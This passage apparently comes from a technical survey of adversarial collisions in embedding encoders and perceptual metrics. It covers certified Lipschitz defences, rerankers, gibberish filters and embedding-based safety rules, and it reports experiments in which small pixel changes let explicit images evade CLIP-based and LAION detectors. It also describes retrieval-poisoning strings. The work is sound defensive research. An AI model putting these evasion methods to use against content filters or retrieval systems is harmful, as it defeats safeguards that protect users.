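On these tests, adversarial training made CLIP more accurate even without an attack, although Zhang, Jha and colleagues had expected it to make embeddings much less accurate. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that carry little meaning for people, making the encoder rely more on shapes and objects. However, the robust encoders were less accurate at classifying unaltered images.

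The fine-tuning on NIGHTS used only unattacked images, but it raised accuracy under attack from 74.3% to 85.6%, possibly because the task needs only a few features and the adversarial training had already made those robust. TeCoA, a related method that trains with class labels, reached a slightly higher 87.2% on NIGHTS under attack after fine-tuning, but FARE worked better on other tasks, such as detecting disallowed images.

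The robust model's 30.2% on BAPPS is worse than guessing, which would score 50%. Many pairs of patches in BAPPS differ only slightly, so a smaller change in the embedding can reverse the model's choice. An encoder that is fairly reliable for comparing whole scenes can therefore be unreliable for judging fine distortions.

Croce and colleagues checked whether their attack was too weak. Running it for longer made little difference, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did no better. When they allowed large enough changes, accuracy fell to zero. The robustness therefore seems real at 4/255, but it doesn't extend to arbitrarily large changes.

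### Starting from a grey image

The same researchers also tried feature inversion, which puts no limit on how much the image can change. They started from a grey image and adjusted it to maximise the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise, so they had found a free collision. With the FARE-trained encoder, the result was a recognisable picture of what the photograph showed.

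These inversion examples suggest that adversarial training can make some free collisions harder to find, even though it only considers small changes. Yang and Zhou likewise found that attacks on an adversarially trained CLIP often had to add visible evidence of the target. But a few examples can't show that free collisions are rare. The search looked for the best match and did not try to avoid resembling the photograph. An attacker could penalise resemblance or start from an unrelated picture. Feather and colleagues also found that, even after adversarial training, late-layer metamers were harder to recognise than natural images.

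These results concern image encoders. For text, Zhang, Jha and colleagues point to methods that train models to give consistent results when synonyms replace the original words. Such training reduces false mismatches between sentences with the same meaning, but it doesn't directly address false matches with unrelated text, because a string of symbols that a model wrongly matches to a question is not a rewording of that question.

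### A certified metric

To prove that small changes are harmless, a designer can build an encoder that never increases distances:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

Such a function is called 1-Lipschitz. The matrix W in the earlier linear encoder example is not 1-Lipschitz, because it stretches some vectors by a factor of √3, but W/√3 is. A network built entirely from 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz, because no layer can increase the distance between two inputs.

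*LipSim* (2023), later work by Ghazanfari and colleagues, applies this idea to a perceptual metric. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate DreamSim, then fine-tuned it on the human choices in NIGHTS. The metric still compares embeddings by cosine similarity. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 preserves the 1-Lipschitz property if the network's outputs have length at least 1.

The guarantee for a 2AFC choice follows in a few steps. Let r be the reference, a the image that the metric prefers and b the other image, all with embeddings of length 1. The metric's margin is

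m = f(r) · f(a) − f(r) · f(b) = f(r) · (f(a) − f(b))

If an attacker changes r by δ, the margin changes by (f(r + δ) − f(r)) · (f(a) − f(b)). An inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the first vector is no longer than δ. The margin therefore changes by at most ‖δ‖ ‖f(a) − f(b)‖, and the choice cannot reverse as long as

‖δ‖ < m / ‖f(a) − f(b)‖

Suppose r has a cosine of 0.8 with a and 0.6 with b, and the embeddings of a and b are 1 apart. The margin is 0.2, so the certified radius is also 0.2. In a 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach that radius by changing every value by 0.13 grey levels, or a single value by 51.

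This formula cannot certify a radius above 1, because f(r) has length 1 and m therefore cannot exceed ‖f(a) − f(b)‖. Changing every value in such an image by one grey level gives an L2 distance of about 1.5, so the certificate is a proof only for very small changes.

Attacks outside the certified radius can still succeed. Croce and colleagues attacked LipSim with changes of up to 3 in L2 distance, three times the largest radius the formula allows. LipSim's accuracy on NIGHTS fell from 85.1% to 53.1%. Under the same limit, the accuracy of the fine-tuned CLIP with FARE, which has no such certificate, fell from 95.3% to 81.6%. When each pixel could change by up to 4/255, LipSim's accuracy fell to 32.8%.

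Raising the margin used to fine-tune LipSim from 0.2 to 0.5 improved its accuracy under the L2 attack from 46.6% to 53.1% but lowered its accuracy without an attack from 88.5% to 85.1%. Gushchin and colleagues consider certified defences too slow for real-time use.

### Why a small radius does not cover free collisions

A 1-Lipschitz encoder keeps the embeddings of nearby images close together, but it can also give distant images similar embeddings. For example, an encoder that gives every image the same embedding is 1-Lipschitz, even though all its inputs collide.

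For a proximity predicate, the certificate guarantees that if an image's embedding lies 0.75 outside the accepted distance from a reference, no change to the image of length less than 0.75 can produce a match. Two photographs that differ by 80 grey levels are about 122 apart in L2 distance. The certificate therefore covers only a tiny region around the starting image, and an attacker who can change a photograph or random noise without limit isn't confined to that region.

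Ruling out free collisions would require the opposite guarantee, a minimum distance between the embeddings of any two inputs with different meanings. To state that guarantee, a designer would first need a reliable test for differences in meaning, which the metric was supposed to provide.

Enlarging the certified radius doesn't solve this either. In an example from Zhang, Jha and colleagues with a pixel limit of 30% of the full range, some larger changes leave a picture looking much the same, while some smaller ones make it show something else. A radius that covers all the harmless changes would therefore also force the encoder to treat some meaningful ones as harmless.

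### Token matching and rerankers

A system can check its matches by another method instead of repairing the encoder. Gupta and colleagues examined several such checks on their meaningless strings, which retrieve the same results as ordinary questions.

One alternative is late interaction, used by the search model ColBERTv2. It keeps a vector for every token instead of condensing the whole text into one. Its score finds the closest document token for each query token and adds up the similarities:

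S(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ · dⱼ

Late interaction compares texts using many vectors each, so an attacker has to reproduce a pattern of matches rather than a single direction. Gupta and colleagues found that it made adversarial strings considerably less likely to retrieve the original result, but the search system has to store and compare many more vectors.

A cross-encoder reranker, which reads the query and a candidate document together and scores the pair, weakened the strings further. Because it must run on every pair, systems normally use it only to reorder a short list from a faster search. The strings had been optimised against the encoder that produced the list, not against the reranker.

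That does not settle whether a reranker would stop an attacker who adapts to it. Song and colleagues' nonsense collisions worked against paraphrase models that, like rerankers, read both texts together. A reranker is therefore a useful obstacle to an attacker who has prepared only for the encoder, but an attacker with access to both models could optimise against both.

Requiring two independently trained encoders to agree has the same limitation. Gupta and colleagues found that their strings transferred poorly between encoders, so a second encoder would reject many of them. They did not test strings optimised against several encoders at once. For images, Zhang, Jha and colleagues made joint illusions that worked on two different families of encoder, so requiring agreement gives weaker protection when the attacker can guess which encoders a system uses.

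### Gibberish filters

The most effective check against these particular strings, and one of the simplest, was an existing classifier that detects gibberish. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, it caught every string and wrongly rejected 1.0% of natural queries on two collections and 4.4% on a third. At those rates, a service with a million legitimate queries a day would reject between 10,000 and 44,000 of them. The natural queries came from safety benchmarks, so the rate could differ for product codes, misspelled names or other unusual but legitimate searches.

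The filter tests how a text looks and doesn't change the encoder. Gupta and colleagues didn't test it on fluent collisions, and they leave open whether an attacker could pass the filter while preserving the search result. Earlier methods suggest that some attacks would succeed. Paraphrase models usually misclassified Song and colleagues' fluent collisions, and *Adversarial Decoding* optimises text for readability as well as similarity. A text filter also doesn't protect against optimised images, which can match a target without containing any words.

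## Whether a safety rule can rest on embedding distance

Designers can write a safety rule about meaning by collecting examples instead of defining the meaning. They embed the examples, and the system treats any input whose embedding is close to an example's as it would treat the example itself. A platform might block pictures close to known disallowed ones, and a chatbot might answer only questions close to approved ones. Both rules depend on embedding distance, so an attacker who can shift an input's embedding may be able to get around them.

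### What a rule inherits from its encoder

Let f be the encoder and g whatever the system does with the embedding, so that its decision on an input x is g(f(x)). If two inputs x and x′ have the same embedding, then

g(f(x)) = g(f(x′))

for every possible g. A stricter threshold, another distance or a large classifier trained on the embeddings can't separate the two inputs, because each is just a different g. A proof that g works correctly doesn't help either. If g involves random choices, both inputs face the same odds.

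A rule g applied to the embedding f(x) can classify every input correctly only if f never gives a permitted input and a forbidden one the same embedding. If f meets this condition, a correct g exists, though it may be very hard to find.

The argument applies only to rules that depend on the input through a single encoder. A system that also checks the raw text or a second encoder's embedding may still tell the inputs apart. The argument also assumes that a permitted and a forbidden input have the same embedding, without showing that this happens for any particular encoder or that anyone could find such a pair. Most attacks produce near-collisions, where the embeddings are close but not identical, and the conclusion is weaker for these.

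### How far a near-collision can move a score

Gupta and colleagues calculated how much a score can change in a near-collision. Let q and q* be two embeddings of length 1 with cosine c, and let a be the unit-length embedding of any item that the system compares with them. The distance between q and q* is √(2 − 2c). An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

|q · a − q* · a| = |(q − q*) · a| ≤ ‖q − q*‖ ‖a‖ = √(2 − 2c)

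Replacing q with q* therefore changes the score of any item by at most √(2 − 2c), even if the attacker has never seen that item. If the original score clears a threshold by more than this, the decision can't change. A ranking needs a larger margin, because the top item's score could fall while the runner-up's rises. If the top item leads by m, it is certain to stay on top only when m > 2√(2 − 2c), or equivalently c > 1 − m²/8.

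| Cosine c | Largest possible change in a score | Lead that guarantees the same top item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.9997 | 0.024 | 0.049 |

The meaningless strings that Gupta and colleagues wrote for the CLINC150 questions had a mean cosine of 0.85 with those questions in the encoder BGE-base. At that cosine, the bound allows any score to change by up to 0.55. To guarantee that a top result that leads by 0.05 stays on top, the cosine would have to exceed about 0.9997. The strings still retrieved the same top result as the questions 89% of the time, which the bound does not explain.

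A tighter bound doesn't explain it either. If a₁ and a₂ are the embeddings of the two leading items, the lead changes by (q* − q) · (a₁ − a₂), which is at most √(2 − 2c) ‖a₁ − a₂‖. If the cosine between a₁ and a₂ is 0.8, they are about 0.63 apart, and the bound guarantees a lead of 0.05 only when c exceeds about 0.997, which is still far above 0.85.

A likelier explanation is that the worst case almost never happens by accident. It requires q* − q to point exactly along the line between the two leading items, and a search without access to those items is not directed that way. In 768 dimensions, a random vector of length 0.55 would typically change the lead by only about 0.01. This is roughly consistent with the measurements, in which the median score of the winning intent fell only from 0.862 for the real questions to 0.832 for the strings.

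A designer therefore can't use the bound to show that a rule will withstand near-collisions, and an attacker usually doesn't need a guarantee to succeed. A very sensitive g could separate inputs whose embeddings are 0.55 apart, but it would probably also separate many pairs that belong together, because a photograph and its own caption are typically about 1.19 apart in ImageBind.

### Good examples and bad examples

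An attacker needs a different error depending on whether the rule accepts inputs near good examples or rejects inputs near bad ones.

| | Accept only what is near a good example | Reject what is near a bad example |
|---|---|---|
| Error the attacker needs | A false match with any one good example | A false mismatch with every bad example |
| Effect of adding examples | Gives the attacker more targets | Leaves the attacker fewer ways out |
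| Main error without an attacker | Refuses harmless inputs of a new kind | Lets through harmful inputs of a new kind |

Robust encoders are better suited to rejecting inputs near bad examples. Suppose an encoder never increases distances, and the rule rejects every image whose embedding is within δ of a bad reference r. If a harmful image x lies within δ − ρ of r, then after any change v shorter than ρ,

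‖f(x + v) − f(r)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(r)‖ + ‖v‖ < δ

and the rule still rejects it. The attacker has to make a larger change while keeping the harmful content, perhaps by cropping or redrawing the picture. Such a guarantee does much less for a rule that accepts inputs near good examples, because the attacker can start from any harmful input.

Ordinary mistakes, which happen without any attack on the encoder, also differ in severity. A filter that lets through a new kind of harmful image has failed at its purpose, whereas a chatbot that refuses an unusual but harmless question only annoys the user.

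### LPIPS as a definition of harmless change

Researchers who train image classifiers to resist attacks need to specify which changes to a picture a classifier should ignore. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines them with LPIPS, as the set of all images within a chosen distance ε of the original x:

B(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε }

A classifier meets this specification if it gives every image in B(x) the same label as x. The rule accepts whatever is near a good example, which here is the original image x. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* concludes that B(x) "closely approximates" the set of changes that deceive a classifier without people noticing. It also reports that defences trained on attacks from B(x) work against kinds of attack they weren't trained on.

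The attacks by Kettunen and colleagues show how much, in the worst case, the images inside an embedding ball can differ from those people see as similar. Their false matches show that a ball large enough to include slightly noisy copies of an image can also include pictures of something else. A ball large enough to include their false mismatches, which are nearly invisible changes to an image, would also include most unrelated photographs.

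These findings are compatible with the paper's conclusion. The ball can match human perception well for the changes that common attacks produce and still contain exceptions that only a dedicated search would find. An approximate set can be adequate for training, since a few wrongly labelled images may do little damage. It's much less suitable as a definition of correct behaviour, because a classifier that met that definition perfectly would have to give the original label to every image in the ball, including those that show something else.

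### Verified regions around sentences

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar problem in text. One example is a chatbot that must disclose that it isn't human whenever someone asks. A small classifier uses each sentence's embedding to decide whether the sentence asks this. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer at every point in a region of the embedding space.

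Very small regions are easier to verify but contain few sentences. After adversarial training, the verifier proved between 98% and 99.6% of very small cubes around single sentences. To cover more sentences, Casadio and colleagues also drew boxes around each sentence and several rewordings of it. With adversarially trained classifiers, a precise verifier proved up to 46% of these boxes for questions about being human and up to 83% for medical questions.

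A region of embedding space where a classifier's answer has been proved can still contain sentences for which that answer is wrong. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap. When they asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of this sentence falls inside the proved region, the classifier is certain to get it wrong, because the proof guarantees the same answer at every point there.

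Faulty rewordings were common in one of the two datasets. Two people checked 50 of the language model's rewordings from each dataset. For questions about being human, one person judged that 20% no longer belonged to the original class, and the other put it at 24%. For medical questions the figures were 4% and 0%, although one person was unsure about 26%. The two often disagreed about individual sentences, so these percentages are rough.

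Casadio and colleagues also tried removing every rewording whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or less. This is partly circular, because it uses an encoder to check regions in that encoder's own space. With three different encoders, the filter kept 67%, 79% and 82% of the same rewordings of questions about being human.

They propose reporting an embedding error with every verification result, defined as the share of regions that contain at least one known sentence of the wrong class. If 30 of 1,000 regions contain one, the error is 3%. This is a useful measure of ordinary mistakes, but it depends on which sentences the testers have collected, and an attacker can write new ones. The smallest of the three encoders belongs to the MiniLM family. Against a model in that family, Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE attack raised the cosine similarity between a target query and a text with a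 fixed, unrelated message to 0.97. Landing inside a box is harder than reaching a high cosine, because every coordinate has to fall within its limits.

Casadio and colleagues reduce the danger by verifying regions only for the safety-critical class, so an unrelated sentence inside one causes an unnecessary disclosure or refusal. If the regions represented safe questions instead, a dangerous question inside one would be verified as safe. But the proof still doesn't cover a dangerous question whose embedding lies outside every verified region.

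### Detecting disallowed images

Croce and colleagues tested a detector that gives each new image the class of the stored image with the highest cosine similarity to it. The stored set contained 500 neutral images, 500 sexually explicit ones and 500 suggestive ones, which served as a buffer between the other two classes.

The attacker in this test had access to the encoder but not the stored images. The attacker used 16 other images of the desired class and moved the new image's embedding towards theirs, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. The table shows how often the detector still chose the correct class.

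| Metric | Explicit, no attack | Explicit, attacked to look neutral | Neutral, no attack | Neutral, attacked to look explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% | 88.6% | 0.8% |
| LipSim | 65.8% | 26.2% | 69.2% | 35.0% |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |

This detector combines the two kinds of rule, because an attacker gets an explicit image through by moving its embedding away from the explicit examples and towards the neutral ones. With ordinary CLIP, 89% of the attacked explicit images were classified as neutral. Robust CLIP was about as accurate as ordinary CLIP without an attack and much more reliable under attack. It still misclassified a quarter of the attacked explicit images, and someone with many images to upload needs only some of them to get through. It was worse at protecting neutral images from being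 falsely flagged, and about half of them lost their correct label.

A second experiment tested the inheritance argument almost directly. LAION, an organisation that publishes large collections of captioned images, detects explicit images with a small classifier that runs on CLIP embeddings. LAION trained the classifier on 240,000 images and used it to remove about 176 million from one collection. Croce and colleagues attacked only the embeddings, using no information about the classifier, and its detection rate for explicit images fell from 99.6% to 28.2%. The rate fell to zero when the attack also used the classifier.

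The classifier thus inherited most, but not all, of the encoder's weakness. One would expect this from near-collisions, because they leave some differences that a classifier can use.

Combining two encoders helped more. Croce and colleagues rejected an image if either LAION's detector or one based on robust CLIP flagged it. Under attack, LAION's detector caught 28.2% of explicit images, the robust CLIP detector caught 82.8%, and the two together caught 91.0%. The combination might do better against real attackers, because the test counted an image as missed if one altered copy evaded the first detector and another evaded the second, while a real attacker needs a single copy that evades both. This reasoning assumes the separate attacks were about as strong as possible.

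Requiring both detectors to approve an image makes it harder to get an unsafe image accepted, but easier to get a neutral one rejected. Without an attack, the combination accepted 89.6% of neutral images, compared with 98.2% for LAION's detector alone. When the attacker tried to get neutral images rejected, the combination accepted only 9.3%.

### Why no single limit fits

Tramèr and colleagues show that a better choice of distance limit can't solve the problem if the distance doesn't match people's judgments about which changes matter. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different correct label. Under a mismatched distance, a larger change can leave the correct label the same. A classifier that ignores only changes smaller than ε* may react to that harmless larger change. If it ignores changes somewhat larger than ε*, it will miss one that matters.

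In one example, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while people can't see a random change of the same size. An example from Zhang, Jha and colleagues with a pixel limit of 30% shows the same thing.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the consequences on a classifier for handwritten digits. It was proven to give at least 87% of test images their original label, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 40% of its range. The researchers altered 100 digits within this limit to make them look like other digits, and asked 40 people to label the results. The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the images but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 digits that one researcher altered by hand, it agreed with people on just 12%. The proof was correct, but the limit included changes that people regard as meaningful.

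In another test, which changed a small number of pixels so that people read a different digit, training for robustness made networks agree with people less often. An ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of these images, while five robust ones agreed on between 27% and 58%.

A distance that always agrees with human labels would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define such a distance as 0 between inputs of the same class and 1 between all others. If a safety rule's proximity test is right about every input, it is already a perfect classifier of what the rule permits. A rule that uses embeddings still has to classify inputs, though embeddings may make that easier.

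These findings don't rule out useful rules. A task that is hard in general can be manageable in a narrow domain, and many applications can tolerate some errors. The results on digits concern a network's final decisions, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that the trade-off implies nothing about its inner features. They cite work in which robust training made it harder to find inputs with different labels but nearly the same features. Consistent with this, Croce and colleagues recovered recognisable pictures from robust CLIP's embeddings.

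### What can stand in an attacker's way

A collision matters only if an attacker can find it and the colliding input still serves the attacker's purpose. A string of random symbols may match an approved question, but it can't convey a harmful request to a reader. Zhong and colleagues' poisoned passages were much less effective when they had to contain a message, though GASLITE largely overcame this limit when the attack targeted a single known query. Images offer less protection, because an attacker can usually change a picture's embedding without changing what people see in it.

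Keeping the encoder secret also helps. Gupta and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that their strings depend on one encoder, and they leave open whether strings optimised against several common encoders would work on an unknown one. For images, optimising against many encoders at once did produce changes that worked on new ones. An attacker can also learn from a secret encoder's outputs, as the attack on Amazon's Titan showed. Many systems use public encoders, so they can't rely on secrecy.

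Some evidence also suggests that sentence-similarity models are harder to fool than other language models. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) studies attacks that reword a text until a classifier changes its answer. These attacks use a similarity model to check that the new text keeps the original meaning. If that check is wrong, the classifier may be right to change its answer, and the error is the similarity model's. Morris calls this a second-order adversarial example, and an actual classifier error a first-order one.

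Morris compared an attack on classifiers with an attack on similarity models, using 100 texts from each of three datasets. The classifier attack replaced words with synonyms to make a classifier mislabel the text. The similarity attack replaced at least three words with their antonyms (such as "love" with "hate") and succeeded if the similarity score stayed above a threshold. At any given threshold, the classifier attack succeeded more than twice as often.

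But the comparison was unequal. Many words have no antonym, and both attacks allowed only replacements that a language model rated as likely in context, so the attack on the similarity models had few options. Later attacks had much more success with unrelated texts and optimised strings, which this one didn't try. The results also depended on the model. Morris considers the Universal Sentence Encoder effective as a check on meaning and BERTScore "nearly ineffectual", but neither scored especially high on the paper's own measure of how well a check separates the two kinds of example. The study is reasonable evidence that a few word swaps often fail to fool a sentence encoder, but it shows little about an attacker who can write anything.

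### When a training process does the searching

Collisions can arise without an attacker. Engineers also use similarity as a training signal, rewarding a model when its output is close to a target embedding or penalising it for a large LPIPS distance. Training then favours any output that improves the score, including outputs that the metric wrongly rates as similar.

Even choosing the highest-scoring of several outputs favors those whose scores are too high. Suppose each output's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Among outputs chosen for a high score, error accounts on average for half of the score's advantage over the mean. If the errors have half the spread of the true quality, the share is one fifth. Gradient-based training can increase this share because it isn't limited to the errors that occur in ordinary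 outputs.

The texts that Morris discusses, for example, came from earlier attacks that were designed to fool only a classifier and used a similarity model as a safeguard. Even so, people judged that the texts kept their meaning only about 65% of the time. A text that fooled the classifier and passed the similarity check counted as a success, even if its meaning had changed.

Optimising an image directly for similarity can produce nonsense. When Croce and colleagues repeated their grey-image search with sentence embeddings as targets, ordinary CLIP again mostly gave noise, while robust CLIP gave pictures in which the subject of the sentence was clearly recognisable. Optimising many altered copies of the picture together could produce something meaningful even with ordinary CLIP, though robust CLIP's pictures were better.

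Gupta and colleagues found that a text score can improve while the text stays meaningless to readers. For scientific claims embedded with BGE-base, increasing the search from 2,000 to 50,000 attempts raised the mean cosine from 0.76 to 0.83 and the share of strings that retrieved the same top paper from 27% to 53%. However, the search could use only very short fragments, so it could not produce a real paraphrase. A language model trained on the same score would start from fluent text and might more easily raise the score by improving the wording, at least at first.

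Training a whole network leaves less room to exploit a similarity metric's errors than adjusting a single image does, because the same weights have to work for many inputs. This may be why Kettunen and colleagues usually saw only mild problems when they trained networks with LPIPS as the loss.

Keeping the encoder secret doesn't help here, because the training process has access to it and usually to its gradients. Robust encoders, averaging and early stopping should help. Engineers can also monitor the score from a second encoder not used in training. If the training score keeps rising while the second score doesn't, as in Yang and Zhou's longer attack on CLIP, the model is probably exploiting the training encoder. The second score stays informative only while nobody optimises it, and using it to choose the best of many training runs would already start to optimise it.
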